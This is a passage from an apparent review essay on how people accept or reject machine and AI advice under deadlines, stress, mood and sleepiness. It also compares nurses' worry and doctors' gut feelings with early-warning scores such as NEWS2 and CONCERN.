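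When a person and a machine disagree on a yes-or-no question and there is no time to check, the person should follow whichever of them is usually more accurate. This rule assumes that they make their mistakes independently and that a wrong yes is as harmful as a wrong no. Hua's participants should have followed the system even after ten seconds, because it was right in about 90% of their disagreements. A luggage screener who is right 90% of the time should not defer to an aid that is right 85% of the time. If haste reduces her accuracy to 84%, she and the aid are about equally likely to be right when they disagree.

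Real decisions often break the rule's assumptions. A machine's average accuracy is a poor guide in unusual cases, as when Patriot crews relied on software suited to missile attacks in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Some errors may also do more harm than others. A screener who follows a false all-clear may let a weapon onto an aircraft, whereas following a false alarm wastes a few minutes on a second search. And someone who accepts every answer because there is no time to check no longer guards against the machine's errors, even if accepting is the best choice available.

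### Puzzles and tissue samples with a countdown

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave report separate results for right and wrong advice under a deadline. They gave 485 people reasoning puzzles and an optional AI chatbot, secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. They randomly assigned 228 people to a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle and gave the other 257 no limit. Each person also solved one puzzle without the chatbot. When the chatbot was available, participants opened it on about half of the puzzles.

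| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answers | 25.4% | 27.7% |
| Rejected its right answers | 19.7% | 32.6% |
| d′ | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Frequent users' accuracy when it was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users' accuracy when it was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |
| Accuracy on the puzzle without it | 46.9% | 32.6% |

The first two rows cover only puzzles on which people opened the chatbot. They provide no evidence that the deadline made people more willing to accept its answers. If anything, hurried participants rejected more of the correct answers, although some may have run out of time. Sensitivity was close to zero with or without a deadline, and the apparent drop could be due to chance.

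Accuracy among frequent users, who opened the chatbot at least twice, fell by eight or nine percentage points under the deadline, whether the chatbot's answers were right or wrong. Accuracy on the puzzle without the chatbot fell by 14 points. Shaw and Nave conclude that a correct AI can reduce the effect of time pressure. But people chose how often to use the chatbot, so frequent users may have differed from the rest in other ways.

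In a further experiment without a deadline, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the machine's wrong answers and 8% of its right ones, compared with 20% and 12% for people without payment or feedback. Their d′ was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for the others. Payment and feedback can therefore make people much better at catching errors in such puzzles, and they mattered more than the 30-second limit.

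In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. For half of the images, a countdown gave them ten seconds per image. They switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one when shown a wrong AI estimate in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and the same number without it. But in these cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it.

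The pathologists also moved further towards the AI's estimates when hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (copying it), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. This is some evidence that they were more willing to accept advice. However, when people are hurried, their two estimates of the same image will probably differ more by chance, which would also raise this score.

The effect of extra time may depend on when people get it. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026) cites studies in which people relied more on an AI when they had little time to look at a case before seeing its advice, and followed it less blindly when they had enough time afterward. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes research in which people with more time were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide but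 tended to defer more to wrong advice. Extra time helps only if people use it to check the advice and have other information to compare it with.

### Does intuition survive a deadline?

Klein's fire commanders recognised situations quickly, which suggests that people should still get hunches about a machine's mistakes when a deadline rules out slower analysis. Some evidence supports this. People compare faces fairly quickly, and before Hua's participants saw any advice, cutting their time from ten seconds to two lowered their accuracy by only about five percentage points. The 30-second limit lowered the accuracy of Shaw and Nave's participants by 14 points on puzzles designed to tempt people into a wrong first answer. But the tasks and deadlines were too different for a fair comparison, and judging a face is not the same as sensing that a machine has misjudged it.

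Quick recognition also needs enough information. Hua and colleagues cite an experiment in which people matched nearly 90% of faces correctly after two seconds but only about 60% after a fifth of a second.

People in a hurry may also rely more on what usually happens. In the luggage experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. Participants with five seconds were about five percentage points more accurate when a weapon was there than when it was elsewhere, while those with ten seconds were equally accurate in both cases. Such expectations help in typical cases, but a machine's rare mistakes may occur in unusual ones.

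Time pressure affects experts too, as Mosier's study of hurried pilots showed. Hua and colleagues cite research in which both novices and professional facial examiners matched faces less accurately after two seconds than after 30.

van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020), in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, tested 85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and eight nurses. They answered 16 clinical questions from memory, then again with three, six or nine minutes to search the medical literature. When they felt little time pressure, searching raised their share of correct answers from 36% to 65%. When they felt rushed, it rose only from 31% to 41%, and they more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

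Students, physicians and nurses showed similar patterns, but 24 clinicians are too few to rule out a modest advantage for experience. The researchers grouped answers by how rushed people said they felt, which may partly reflect how difficult the questions were. The search tool supplied articles rather than recommendations, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about automated advice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* found that more experienced professionals relied less on the AI, but did not examine whether experience protected them from the effects of the countdown. None of these experiments compared how well experts and novices reject wrong recommendations under short and long deadlines. Testing the claim about intuition would also require some errors that experts could recognise at a glance and others that they would have to work out.

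## Threat, mood and stress in experiments with machine advice

A deadline can frighten people as well as rush them. The crew of the USS Vincennes misread their displays during a gun battle. Separating three things that people call emotion helps to show whether the fear itself does harm.

A nurse may be cheerful because her holiday starts tomorrow, a mood unrelated to her task. She may be tense because the ward is full and a mistake could kill someone, which is stress caused by the task. Or she may feel uneasy about one dose on the screen, much as clinicians sometimes do about a patient.

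Only her unease about the dose is evidence of whether the machine is wrong. Her cheerfulness about her holiday and her tension about the full ward are the same whether the recommendation is right or wrong. Mood and stress may change how readily she objects (her response bias) or how carefully she looks, which affects her sensitivity (d′), but she can't use them to work out which dose to doubt. Stress would be a clue only if the machine tended to fail on the patients who made her tense.

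### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people decide whether to fire missiles from a simulated drone. Participants saw eight aerial images of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared unmarked, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

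Participants gave an answer, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and then chose whether to fire. The robot warned them that it could be wrong. In fact, it had not analysed the images, and it disagreed with a random half of each person's answers. Participants did this 12 times without learning whether they had been right.

To make the stakes feel real, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also explained that sparing every target would not protect the innocent, because surviving enemies would kill civilians. If a participant fired, an animation showed the site exploding.

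| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed their identification when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Kept their identification when it agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

The students were right 72% of the time and the robot contradicted them at random, so it was wrong in about 72% of their disagreements and they would have done best to ignore it. If their initial accuracy was the same whether or not the robot then disagreed, the averages imply that they rejected about 47% of its wrong objections and 28% of its right ones, a d′ of about 0.5. The same calculation for the online group gives a d′ of about −0.2. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding that people in both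 experiments were less likely to reverse a correct answer than a mistaken one, so the online figure deserves little weight.

The students who reversed their answer had been less confident to begin with, rating their confidence at 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. The online participants also thought the robot was better at the task than they were, rating its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

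The experiments can't show that the life-or-death setting made people give way to the machine. Holbrook and colleagues did not try to vary participants' emotions, ran no version with trivial stakes for comparison, and write that the task was not particularly stressful. Hua's participants, with no lives at stake, still gave way to a face-recognition system in about half of their disagreements with it, although that system was usually right.

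Participants were more skeptical of a robot's military advice in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions. They questioned whether a program could understand right and wrong, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody mentioned following the advice blindly. However, resolving a moral dilemma differs from remembering a symbol, and these written comments don't measure what people did.

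### Happy, sad and angry users

Early research on trust in automation focused on people's beliefs about a machine, such as how reliable they thought it was. Merritt (2011), in *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions*, studied users' moods and emotions, and linked happiness to greater liking for an automated aid and greater trust in it. *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* (2023) reports a similar link for drivers and the automated agents in their cars.

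*Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation* (Shirase, 2026), a dissertation that Merritt supervised, casts doubt on how general this is. Shirase tested happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear in people using an aid to screen X-ray images, and succeeded in inducing some of these emotions but found no significant relationship between them and either trust in the aid or reliance on it. People's general tendency to trust strongly predicted their initial trust in the aid.

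A null result doesn't prove that mood has no effect, especially if some of the mood inductions failed. Even the positive results don't show that happy people are worse at spotting errors, because liking a machine more may change only their response bias.

### Two predictions about stress

Stress could plausibly make people either more or less likely to accept wrong advice from a machine. One theory is that it narrows attention and weakens working memory, so people fall back on habit. Someone who uses a mostly reliable machine every day is in the habit of accepting its recommendations. Under stress, that person would then check fewer instruments and miss more errors.

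The rival theory is that stress makes people watchful and more concerned with avoiding danger, so they would put more effort into checking and catch more errors. They might also reject more right answers if they became warier but no better informed.

Many experiments can't distinguish between these because they measure only how much people say they trust the machine. Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026) show in *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction* that this measure can be misleading. They asked 36 people to read about a Covid-19 emergency and imagine themselves in it for three minutes. Three groups read stories of different severity. Negative feelings and skin conductance, a physical sign of arousal, increased in the group with the most severe story.

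Participants in a high-stress and a low-stress group made choices about life in quarantine, such as which supplies to buy, and saw an AI's suggestions. The high-stress group rated their trust in the AI at 3.7 out of 7, compared with 4.7 in the low-stress group, a difference of more than one standard deviation. Yet they did not follow it significantly less. When buying for a group, they adopted 55% of the suggestions that conflicted with their own choice, compared with 30% in the low-stress group. This is the opposite of what their lower trust would suggest, though with 12 people in each group, the gap could easily be chance. Several said they were unsure what other people needed and assumed the AI knew better. None of the questions had a right answer, so the experiment can't show whether stress affected anyone's ability to spot bad advice.

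In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf gave people two AI partners, one reliable and one unreliable, in a pattern-learning task. They induced stress with the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people typically give a speech and do difficult mental arithmetic. They also offered some people money. Stress affected reliance on the reliable partner, but had less effect, if any, on reliance on the unreliable one. Money had a stronger effect than stress.

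If stress made people better at detecting bad advice, it should have changed how they treated the unreliable partner. But stressed people with money at stake took longest when they decided against the AI, which looks more like deliberation than habit. A partner's overall reliability is also only a rough substitute for scoring each right and wrong answer separately.

### Losing money and losing sleep

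Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, did score them separately. They had 302 online workers each judge whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice, which was wrong for half of the reviews. For eight reviews, a right answer earned a 50-cent bonus. For another eight, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. For the remaining eight, people earned the bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

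Haduong and Smith then calculated how often people with a wrong first answer switched after right advice, and how often people with a right first answer kept it after wrong advice. The threat of losing money lowered the second rate by about 6% when the AI gave no explanation and by about 8% when ChatGPT supplied one. ChatGPT would write an explanation for either verdict, so its explanations didn't indicate whether the AI was right. The time limit did more harm, significantly lowering both rates when people were given ChatGPT's explanations.

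The results of the statistical model covering all the conditions favour the first theory. Pressure clearly made people worse at keeping their right answers when the machine was wrong, but had no clear effect on whether they accepted right advice.

This evidence is limited for two reasons. People can tell these fake reviews from real ones only about 55% of the time, so participants had almost no basis for judging the advice. Also, Haduong and Smith attribute the effect of the time limit to anxiety but did not measure anxiety. People took about 20 seconds per review under the limit, ten fewer than they were allowed, so they were certainly rushing, but they may not have been anxious. The threat of a loss slowed people down. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, with little change in overall accuracy.

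Money helped participants in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). When it was at stake, they said more often that they didn't know, and those shown AI advice gave more correct answers. They also asked for the advice much less often when they could choose whether to see it. Shaw and Nave's participants likewise caught more of a chatbot's errors when they received payment and feedback. A reward can make people try harder without frightening them, so none of these experiments isolates the effect of fear.

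The best evidence for the second theory comes from a study of tiredness rather than fear. Thirty-two engineering students managed a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. They could check each diagnosis by clicking on the relevant readings. After many correct diagnoses, the aid gave a single wrong one. Half of the students received it during the day and half in the early morning, after more than 20 hours awake.

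Seven of the 16 rested students followed the wrong diagnosis, but only one of the 16 sleepy ones did. The sleepy students checked more thoroughly. At night they looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% during the day, and took about three seconds longer to do it. They were not simply rejecting the aid's advice, since students with the aid chose the right repair for more than 98% of faults both by day and by night.

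The rested students who caught the error had also looked at every relevant reading, while those who missed it had looked at about 62% on average. So students caught the error through explicit checks. Sleepy students apparently checked more because they knew they were not at their best, but they responded more slowly to a secondary task. One wrong diagnosis per student is a small test, but a drop from seven to one is hard to reconcile with the idea that tired people just let the machine decide.

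### When people can compensate

These results may be compatible if people under strain try to keep doing their most important task well, but succeed only when they have enough time. The sleepy students could spend a few extra seconds on the readings, while a person with 30 seconds to judge a confusing hotel review has less time to spare and no readings to consult.

Stress research that doesn't involve machines offers some support. In *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, Doroc, Yadav and Murawski gave 42 students problems with objectively right answers, under stress and under calmer conditions. According to Pursuit's *Stressed and rushed?*, a summary by the researchers, stress had little or no effect on the quality of decisions until they combined it with time pressure.

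Stress may affect intuition differently from deliberate problem-solving. *Personality, Stress, and Intuition* describes an experiment in which 49 students took a version of the Trier test and then quickly judged whether words belonged together. The effect of a rise in cortisol, a stress hormone, depended on how well a student regulated emotions. If that carries over to machine advice, an average across all operators could hide the fact that stress helps some people and harms others.

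There is also a little evidence of narrowed attention. In *The Effect of Automated Agents on Individual Performance Under Induced Stress*, people under time pressure and exposed to distracting noise focused on immediate concerns and found it hard to consider several options. But the experimenters attribute this to working alongside automated agents, not to the stress.

These experiments don't settle which theory is right. The evidence for habit comes mainly from an experiment that did not measure fear and used a task people could barely do, while vigilance is supported only by results on sleepiness and on a single planted error. No experiment combined making people afraid, confirming that they were, and counting how often they rejected both right and wrong advice.

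People who are alert to danger can still miss a machine's mistakes, and which mistakes they catch may depend on which outcome they fear. A sailor who expects an attack has reason to question a display that shows nothing, but may accept a false alarm at once. Holbrook's participants, by contrast, were less willing to abandon a judgement that a target was civilian than a judgement that it was an enemy, so the robot's advice was more likely to dissuade them from killing than to persuade them to kill.

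### Unease about one answer

Feelings about a particular answer seem more useful than general stress for detecting errors, though the evidence is mixed. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people judged whether two faces matched, saw an AI's advice, and rated their confidence in their final decision. They were more confident when they had correctly rejected wrong advice than when they had followed wrong advice or rejected correct advice, so lower confidence was some indication of a mistake.

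However, people who had rightly switched to the AI's answer were no more confident than people who had made a mistake. A supervisor who rechecked every low-confidence decision would catch errors but also recheck many correct switches. Doubt can also lead people to favour the machine's answer if they doubt their own, as Hua's participants did.

Physical reactions are similarly ambiguous. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025), 30 people listened to songs after one of three music recommenders had predicted whether they would like each one. The recommenders were right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. Listeners knew at once whether they liked a song, and within ten songs their trust ratings reflected the differences in accuracy.

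Participants' pupils also reacted to the predictions. When the 80% recommender predicted that they would dislike a song, their pupils were wider if they actually liked it. When the 20% recommender made the same prediction, their pupils were wider if they disliked the song, as predicted. These directions come from the main text, but a figure caption reverses them. The reaction seems to have followed surprise rather than error, so an unreliable recommender that is unexpectedly right could produce the same reaction as a reliable one that is wrong.

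## Nurses' worry and doctors' gut feelings compared with warning scores

Kahneman and Klein's account of the neonatal nurses omits how often the nurses worried about a healthy baby. Other researchers have counted such false alarms by asking doctors and nurses to record their unease before anyone knew the patient's outcome, then comparing the two. Many hospitals also calculate a warning score for each patient, so researchers can check whether adding unease to the score improves its predictions.

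### How a warning score works

An early-warning score converts a patient's vital signs into points, and staff call for help when the total reaches a threshold. Hospitals across England use one called NEWS2. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) assigns each measurement more points the further it is from normal, and adds two points if the patient needs extra oxygen. The table uses the college's chart, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), to score two invented patients.

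| Measurement | First patient | Points | Second patient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 21 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 | 96% | 0 |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 110 | 1 | 111 | 0 |
| Pulse | 91 | 1 | 90 | 0 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 37.8°C | 0 | 37.8°C | 0 |
| Total | | 5 | | 0 |

A patient with a total of 5 should get an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor, and one with a total of 7 should get an emergency assessment by a critical-care team. The first patient gets an urgent review and the second does not, although each of their measurements differs by at most one unit. I chose these numbers to fall on either side of the cut-offs, and most pairs of similar patients would have closer scores.

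The score does identify patients at risk. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients* (Sebat, Sebat and colleagues, 2026) cites more than eight million published observations in which 0.06% of patients scoring below 5 died within 24 hours, compared with 1.78% of those scoring 5 or more.

### Gut feelings about sick children

In 2004, family doctors and community paediatricians in Flanders, Belgium, recorded their judgements of 3,890 children with acute illnesses. *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) compared two of these judgements with hospital records. One was a clinical impression of whether the illness was serious, based on the child's history and examination. The other was a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if the doctor was unsure why. The doctors recorded both at the end of the consultation, before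 getting any further test results.

Hospitals later admitted 21 of the children for serious infections, mostly pneumonia or kidney infections. The doctors had reported a gut feeling for 13 of them (62%) and for 107 of the other 3,869 (2.8%). This gives a high sensitivity (d′) of about 2.2. But serious infections were so rare that only 11% of the gut feelings were right.

Gut feeling also helped when the examination was reassuring. Doctors' clinical impression was that 3,369 children were not seriously ill, but six of them had a serious infection. The doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong in two of those six and in about 44 of the others. The chance of serious infection was 0.2% overall, 4.4% when the doctor had a gut feeling, and 0.1% when the doctor did not.

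If the doctors had acted on every such feeling, they would have arranged a second opinion or further tests for 46 children and might have caught two of the six missed cases. That seems a reasonable trade-off, but the estimate depends on two children, so the true share of missed cases that gut feeling could catch might be as low as 4%.

Doctors didn't always act on their unease. They did not refer nine of the 21 seriously ill children at the first visit, including four they had a gut feeling about. One was a drowsy five-year-old who did not laugh. The doctor suspected a viral stomach infection and a cold, but the child had a bacterial infection of the lymph vessels.

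A parent's concern that this illness was different from earlier ones was the strongest everyday trigger, multiplying the odds of a gut feeling by about 36. The researchers had told the doctors that a parent's behaviour might cause such feelings, which may have strengthened the link. Drowsiness, changed breathing and weight loss also made a gut feeling more likely. Diarrhoea made one less likely, even though it can be a sign of sepsis in a young child, so gut feelings may be wrong in predictable ways.

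Experience did not make the doctors' gut feelings more accurate. More experienced doctors had fewer of them, perhaps because they had learned to include the same cues in their ordinary assessment.

*What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections in England. Clinicians with a gut feeling were more likely to prescribe antibiotics or refer the child to hospital. But after the researchers adjusted for other factors, gut feeling did not predict whether the child would return in a worse condition.

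This result is weaker evidence against gut feeling than it seems. Pallor and fast breathing contributed to the feeling, so adjusting for such signs may remove much of its value. Treatment prompted by the feeling may also have kept some children from getting worse. But the result still suggests that gut feeling adds little once a clinician has recorded what she can see and hear.

*Value of parental concern and clinician’s gut feeling*, a study of children with fever, found that gut feeling was of limited value in predicting serious bacterial infection, especially when it came from trainee paediatricians. A sense of reassurance did help predict that a child had no such infection.

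Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a simple rule that combines gut feeling with other signs. It flags a child if the doctor has a gut feeling, or if the child is breathless, has a temperature above 39.5°C, or has diarrhoea and is between one and two and a half years old. The rule detects 97% of serious infections but also flags 13% of children without one. Among 1,000 children, five of them seriously ill, it would catch nearly all five and raise about 130 false alarms. Gut feeling alone, at the Belgian rates, would catch about three and raise 28 false alarms.

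### Grading nurses' worry

Hospital nurses see the same patient for hours at a time, so they have more chances than a family doctor to notice a change. The review *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* found that nurses often described being worried before a patient's vital signs changed. But all the studies it covered were retrospective, and a nurse who knows that a patient collapsed may remember more worry than she felt.

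*Capturing early signs of deterioration* (Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem by having nurses on three surgical wards record their worry during every shift, along with any of nine possible reasons for it, including changes in breathing, agitation and a recovery that was not going as expected. Of 3,522 patients, 102 died unexpectedly or needed an unplanned transfer to intensive or high-dependency care. Even among patients whose vital signs had changed only slightly, nurses had worried more often about those who later deteriorated.

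An earlier analysis of the same patients compared nurses' worry with a warning score. It used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated had a higher rating than one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.81 for worry alone, 0.86 for the warning score, and 0.91 for the score combined with worry and its nine indicators. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, these correspond to a d′ of about 1.2, 1.5 and 1.9.

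*Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues, 2018) looked at 18,727 occasions when a patient's vital signs were normal. Nurses were worried on 605 of them (3%) but called a doctor on only 62. More than half of those calls led to necessary treatment. The other 543 worries may have been false alarms or early problems that the nurses dealt with themselves.

Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses on four wards at the Mayo Clinic in the United States to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4, a score called the Worry Factor. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts. Patients who went to intensive care within 24 hours were about 18 times as likely as other patients to have had a rating of 3 or 4, and about 40 times as likely to have had a rating of 4.

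How often the nurses were right depends on what counts as deterioration. Reviewers who didn't know the ratings examined 492 occasions on which a nurse had suspected it. In 77% of them, they agreed that the patient was deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a doctor's visit. But the researchers put the risk of transfer to intensive care at only 2.6% a day after a rating of 3 or 4. That may be too low, because their baseline is 0.15% a day, while the 76 transfers they counted imply about 0.7%. Even so, most patients who worried a nurse did not need intensive care.

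Nurses with less than a year's experience were right less often than more experienced nurses (68% against 79%). Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out that nurses observe patients repeatedly and get quick feedback, which are good conditions for developing intuition. The researchers could not tell how much of the nurses' accuracy came from intuition and how much from deliberate reasoning.

The nurses may also have influenced the outcomes they were predicting. They could tell doctors that they were worried, which may have made the doctors more likely to send the patient to intensive care. However, when worry rose to the highest level during a shift, nurses called a doctor or another clinician in 98% of cases, but someone came to the bedside in only 43%.

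### Worry and the score in the same patients

Romero-Brufau and colleagues compared the Worry Factor only with published results for warning scores. *Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale* (Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2024) tested nurses and NEWS on the same 313 patients in a Belgian hospital. Nurses rated nine signs, such as restlessness, a staring gaze and a change in skin colour, and a total of 5 or more counted as an alarm. Within 24 hours, ten patients died, needed an emergency resuscitation call or went to intensive care unexpectedly.

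| Trigger for calling help | Events caught, of 10 | False alarms, among 303 other patients |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS of 5 or more | 3 | 8 |
| Nurses' scale of 5 or more | 9 | 22 |
| Either | 10 | 28 |

The last row is an inference from the overlap between the two alarms and the point at which Haegdorens and colleagues found the combination worthwhile. Adding NEWS to the nurses' scale caught one more event but also produced six more false alarms. The researchers therefore recommend the combination for hospitals with enough staff to respond to the extra calls, and the nurses' scale alone elsewhere.

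The nurses' scale had a d′ of about 2.7, compared with 1.4 for NEWS. Neither figure is precise, because there were only ten events. The nurses could also see the NEWS result on the bedside monitor, which may have influenced their ratings. A nurse who works through nine named signs is also partly making an explicit check, even though the researchers call the result intuition.

Ambulance crews show a similar trade-off. *Use of prehospital early warning scores to predict short‐term mortality* summarises a 2012 study in which crews using only their judgement identified 62% of critically ill patients and wrongly flagged 6% of the others. Adding a warning score found more of the critically ill patients but raised more false alarms.

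### What the score leaves out

Clinicians can notice many signs that NEWS does not include. Sebat and colleagues examined the records of 4,581 patients in a Californian hospital. Staff had called a rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse, for each of them. The researchers built a model from eight signs that nurses could observe without equipment, including jaundice, cold skin, laboured breathing and skin that looked ashen, blue or mottled. The model predicted death within 24 hours better than NEWS did, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.70.

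The comparison favours the bedside signs because the researchers tested their model on the same patients they used to fit it. These patients were also so ill that 93% already had a NEWS of 5 or more. But simple observations still separated low-risk from high-risk patients well. Of the 520 patients with normal alertness, easy breathing, warm skin and good circulation in the fingertips, only two died within a day, compared with 116 of the 857 who had at least two of these signs abnormal.

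A patient can also be in danger while their vital signs are close to normal. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*, a commentary, gives the example of someone having a heart attack with a NEWS below 5. The patient may have other symptoms that need emergency care but don't add to the score.

Clinicians and relatives can also compare a patient with how they were before. Repeated NEWS measurements show a trend in pulse or blood pressure, but not that a talkative patient has become quiet since yesterday. In the Belgian study of children, parents made this kind of comparison when they said that an illness was unlike earlier ones. In Britain, relatives can act on such concerns under Martha's Rule, which Sebat and colleagues explain allows anyone alarmed about a patient to request an urgent review. The rule followed the death of a 13-year-old girl from sepsis after staff had not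 acted on her family's concerns.

Intuition has an advantage over the formula partly because it uses extra information, such as skin colour or a change in behaviour. A hospital can add these signs to its checklist, as Haegdorens and Douw did, so a better formula could use them too.

### Reading concern from nurses' charts

Nurses leave signs of their concern in the patient's record even if they never rate it. University of Colorado Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* explains that nurses measure a patient differently when they are concerned. A nurse might, for example, check blood pressure at three in the morning when no check is due. Doctors may never see this pattern. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* notes that people rarely view the concerns nurses write in electronic records.

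The CONCERN Early Warning System uses machine learning to calculate a risk score from these patterns every hour. Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University led a year-long trial of it, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial covered 74 hospital units in two American health systems and about 60,000 admissions. The researchers randomly assigned whole units to use the system or continue with usual care.

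In units with CONCERN, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The researchers estimated a 35.6% reduction in risk, somewhat smaller than these raw percentages imply, presumably because they adjusted for differences between the groups. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* lists deaths in hospital and length of stay as the main outcomes, so the researchers did not pick deaths from a long list of secondary results.

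Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that patients in the CONCERN units also went home more than half a day sooner on average. They were about 25% more likely to go to intensive care, which may have saved some of them. The system detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods.

This is strong evidence that the whole system helped patients, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from nurses' intuition. Staff in the CONCERN units also received training and a new display. Nurses may take extra measurements because they feel uneasy, but also because a doctor ordered them or a warning score was high. A model that counts measurements can't easily distinguish these reasons.

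*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much nurses' charting patterns add to vital signs in predicting deterioration. The study used records of 63,285 intensive-care patients in the United States to predict deaths and cardiac arrests 12 hours ahead. A standard warning score identified 24% of the patients who deteriorated, and 12% of its alerts were correct. A model based only on how often nurses recorded observations identified 23%, and 19% of its alerts were correct. The two combined identified 28%, and 26% of their alerts were correct.

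The combination therefore raised about three false alarms for each correct one, compared with seven for the warning score. Part of that improvement may come from training the combined model on patient data, because the researchers used the warning score with its fixed points. The comparison with the charting model is fairer because they trained both models the same way. Even the combined model missed 72% of the patients who deteriorated.

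### Worry about a patient and doubt about a score

The clinicians in these studies were judging patients and were not asked whether a score was wrong. The two judgements overlap when a nurse worries about a patient with a low NEWS, because a low score is in effect a recommendation not to call for urgent help.

The results from Haegdorens and colleagues allow a rough count of such disagreements. NEWS was below 5 for 302 patients, seven of whom deteriorated within a day. The nurses' scale flagged all seven, along with 20 of the other 295 (7%). If each flag counts as an override, the nurses rejected every wrong recommendation and very few right ones. Seven cases are far too few to establish a rate, but this is the closest these studies come to testing whether people can correct a machine.

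Still, a nurse who sees that a patient is grey and restless would call for help even if the hospital had no score. She can correct the score without suspecting that it is wrong, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County did with theirs. The score may also be working as designed, with accurate measurements and the right total, but lack information she has.

Worry is also less useful when a score is wrongly high. If a faulty sensor produces a high score for a healthy patient, the nurse needs a justified sense that the patient is well. The Royal College of Physicians says that concern should always override the score when a clinician wants to escalate care, but it gives no matching rule for ignoring a high score. In *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems*, Danish nurses found early warning scores useful but inflexible, and said they feared making mistakes when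 modifying them.

Nurses can't detect some wrong recommendations by observing the patient. For example, a patient who is comfortable and talking shows no sign that a recommended dose is ten times too high until the nurse has given the drug.

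## Automatic error detection compared with human judgement

A computer could catch a dose that is ten times too high, even if the patient looks well, by comparing it with thousands of earlier prescriptions. This is formal anomaly detection, which uses a statistical rule to flag inputs, outputs or error rates that differ from what is expected. *Better medicine through machine learning* describes a commercial system, MedAware, that flags a prescription if past records make it very unlikely for that kind of patient. When Gordon Schiff and colleagues compared its alerts with patients' charts, three-quarters were valid, and three-quarters of those were clinically useful, or a little over half of all the alerts. MedAware checks doctors' orders, but the same rule would work on a dose recommended by a machine.

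### How people settle disagreements with an AI

Whether detectors improve on human judgement depends on how good that judgement is. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. Doctors had judged skin lesions and colonoscopy videos, and members of the public had judged such things as deepfakes, news headlines and whether offenders would be rearrested. On average, the AI was right 77% of the time.

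People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In these disagreements, they kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong and 66% of the time when it was right. These averages imply a sensitivity to AI errors (d′) of about 0.4 and a clear lean towards rejecting advice (c of about −0.6).

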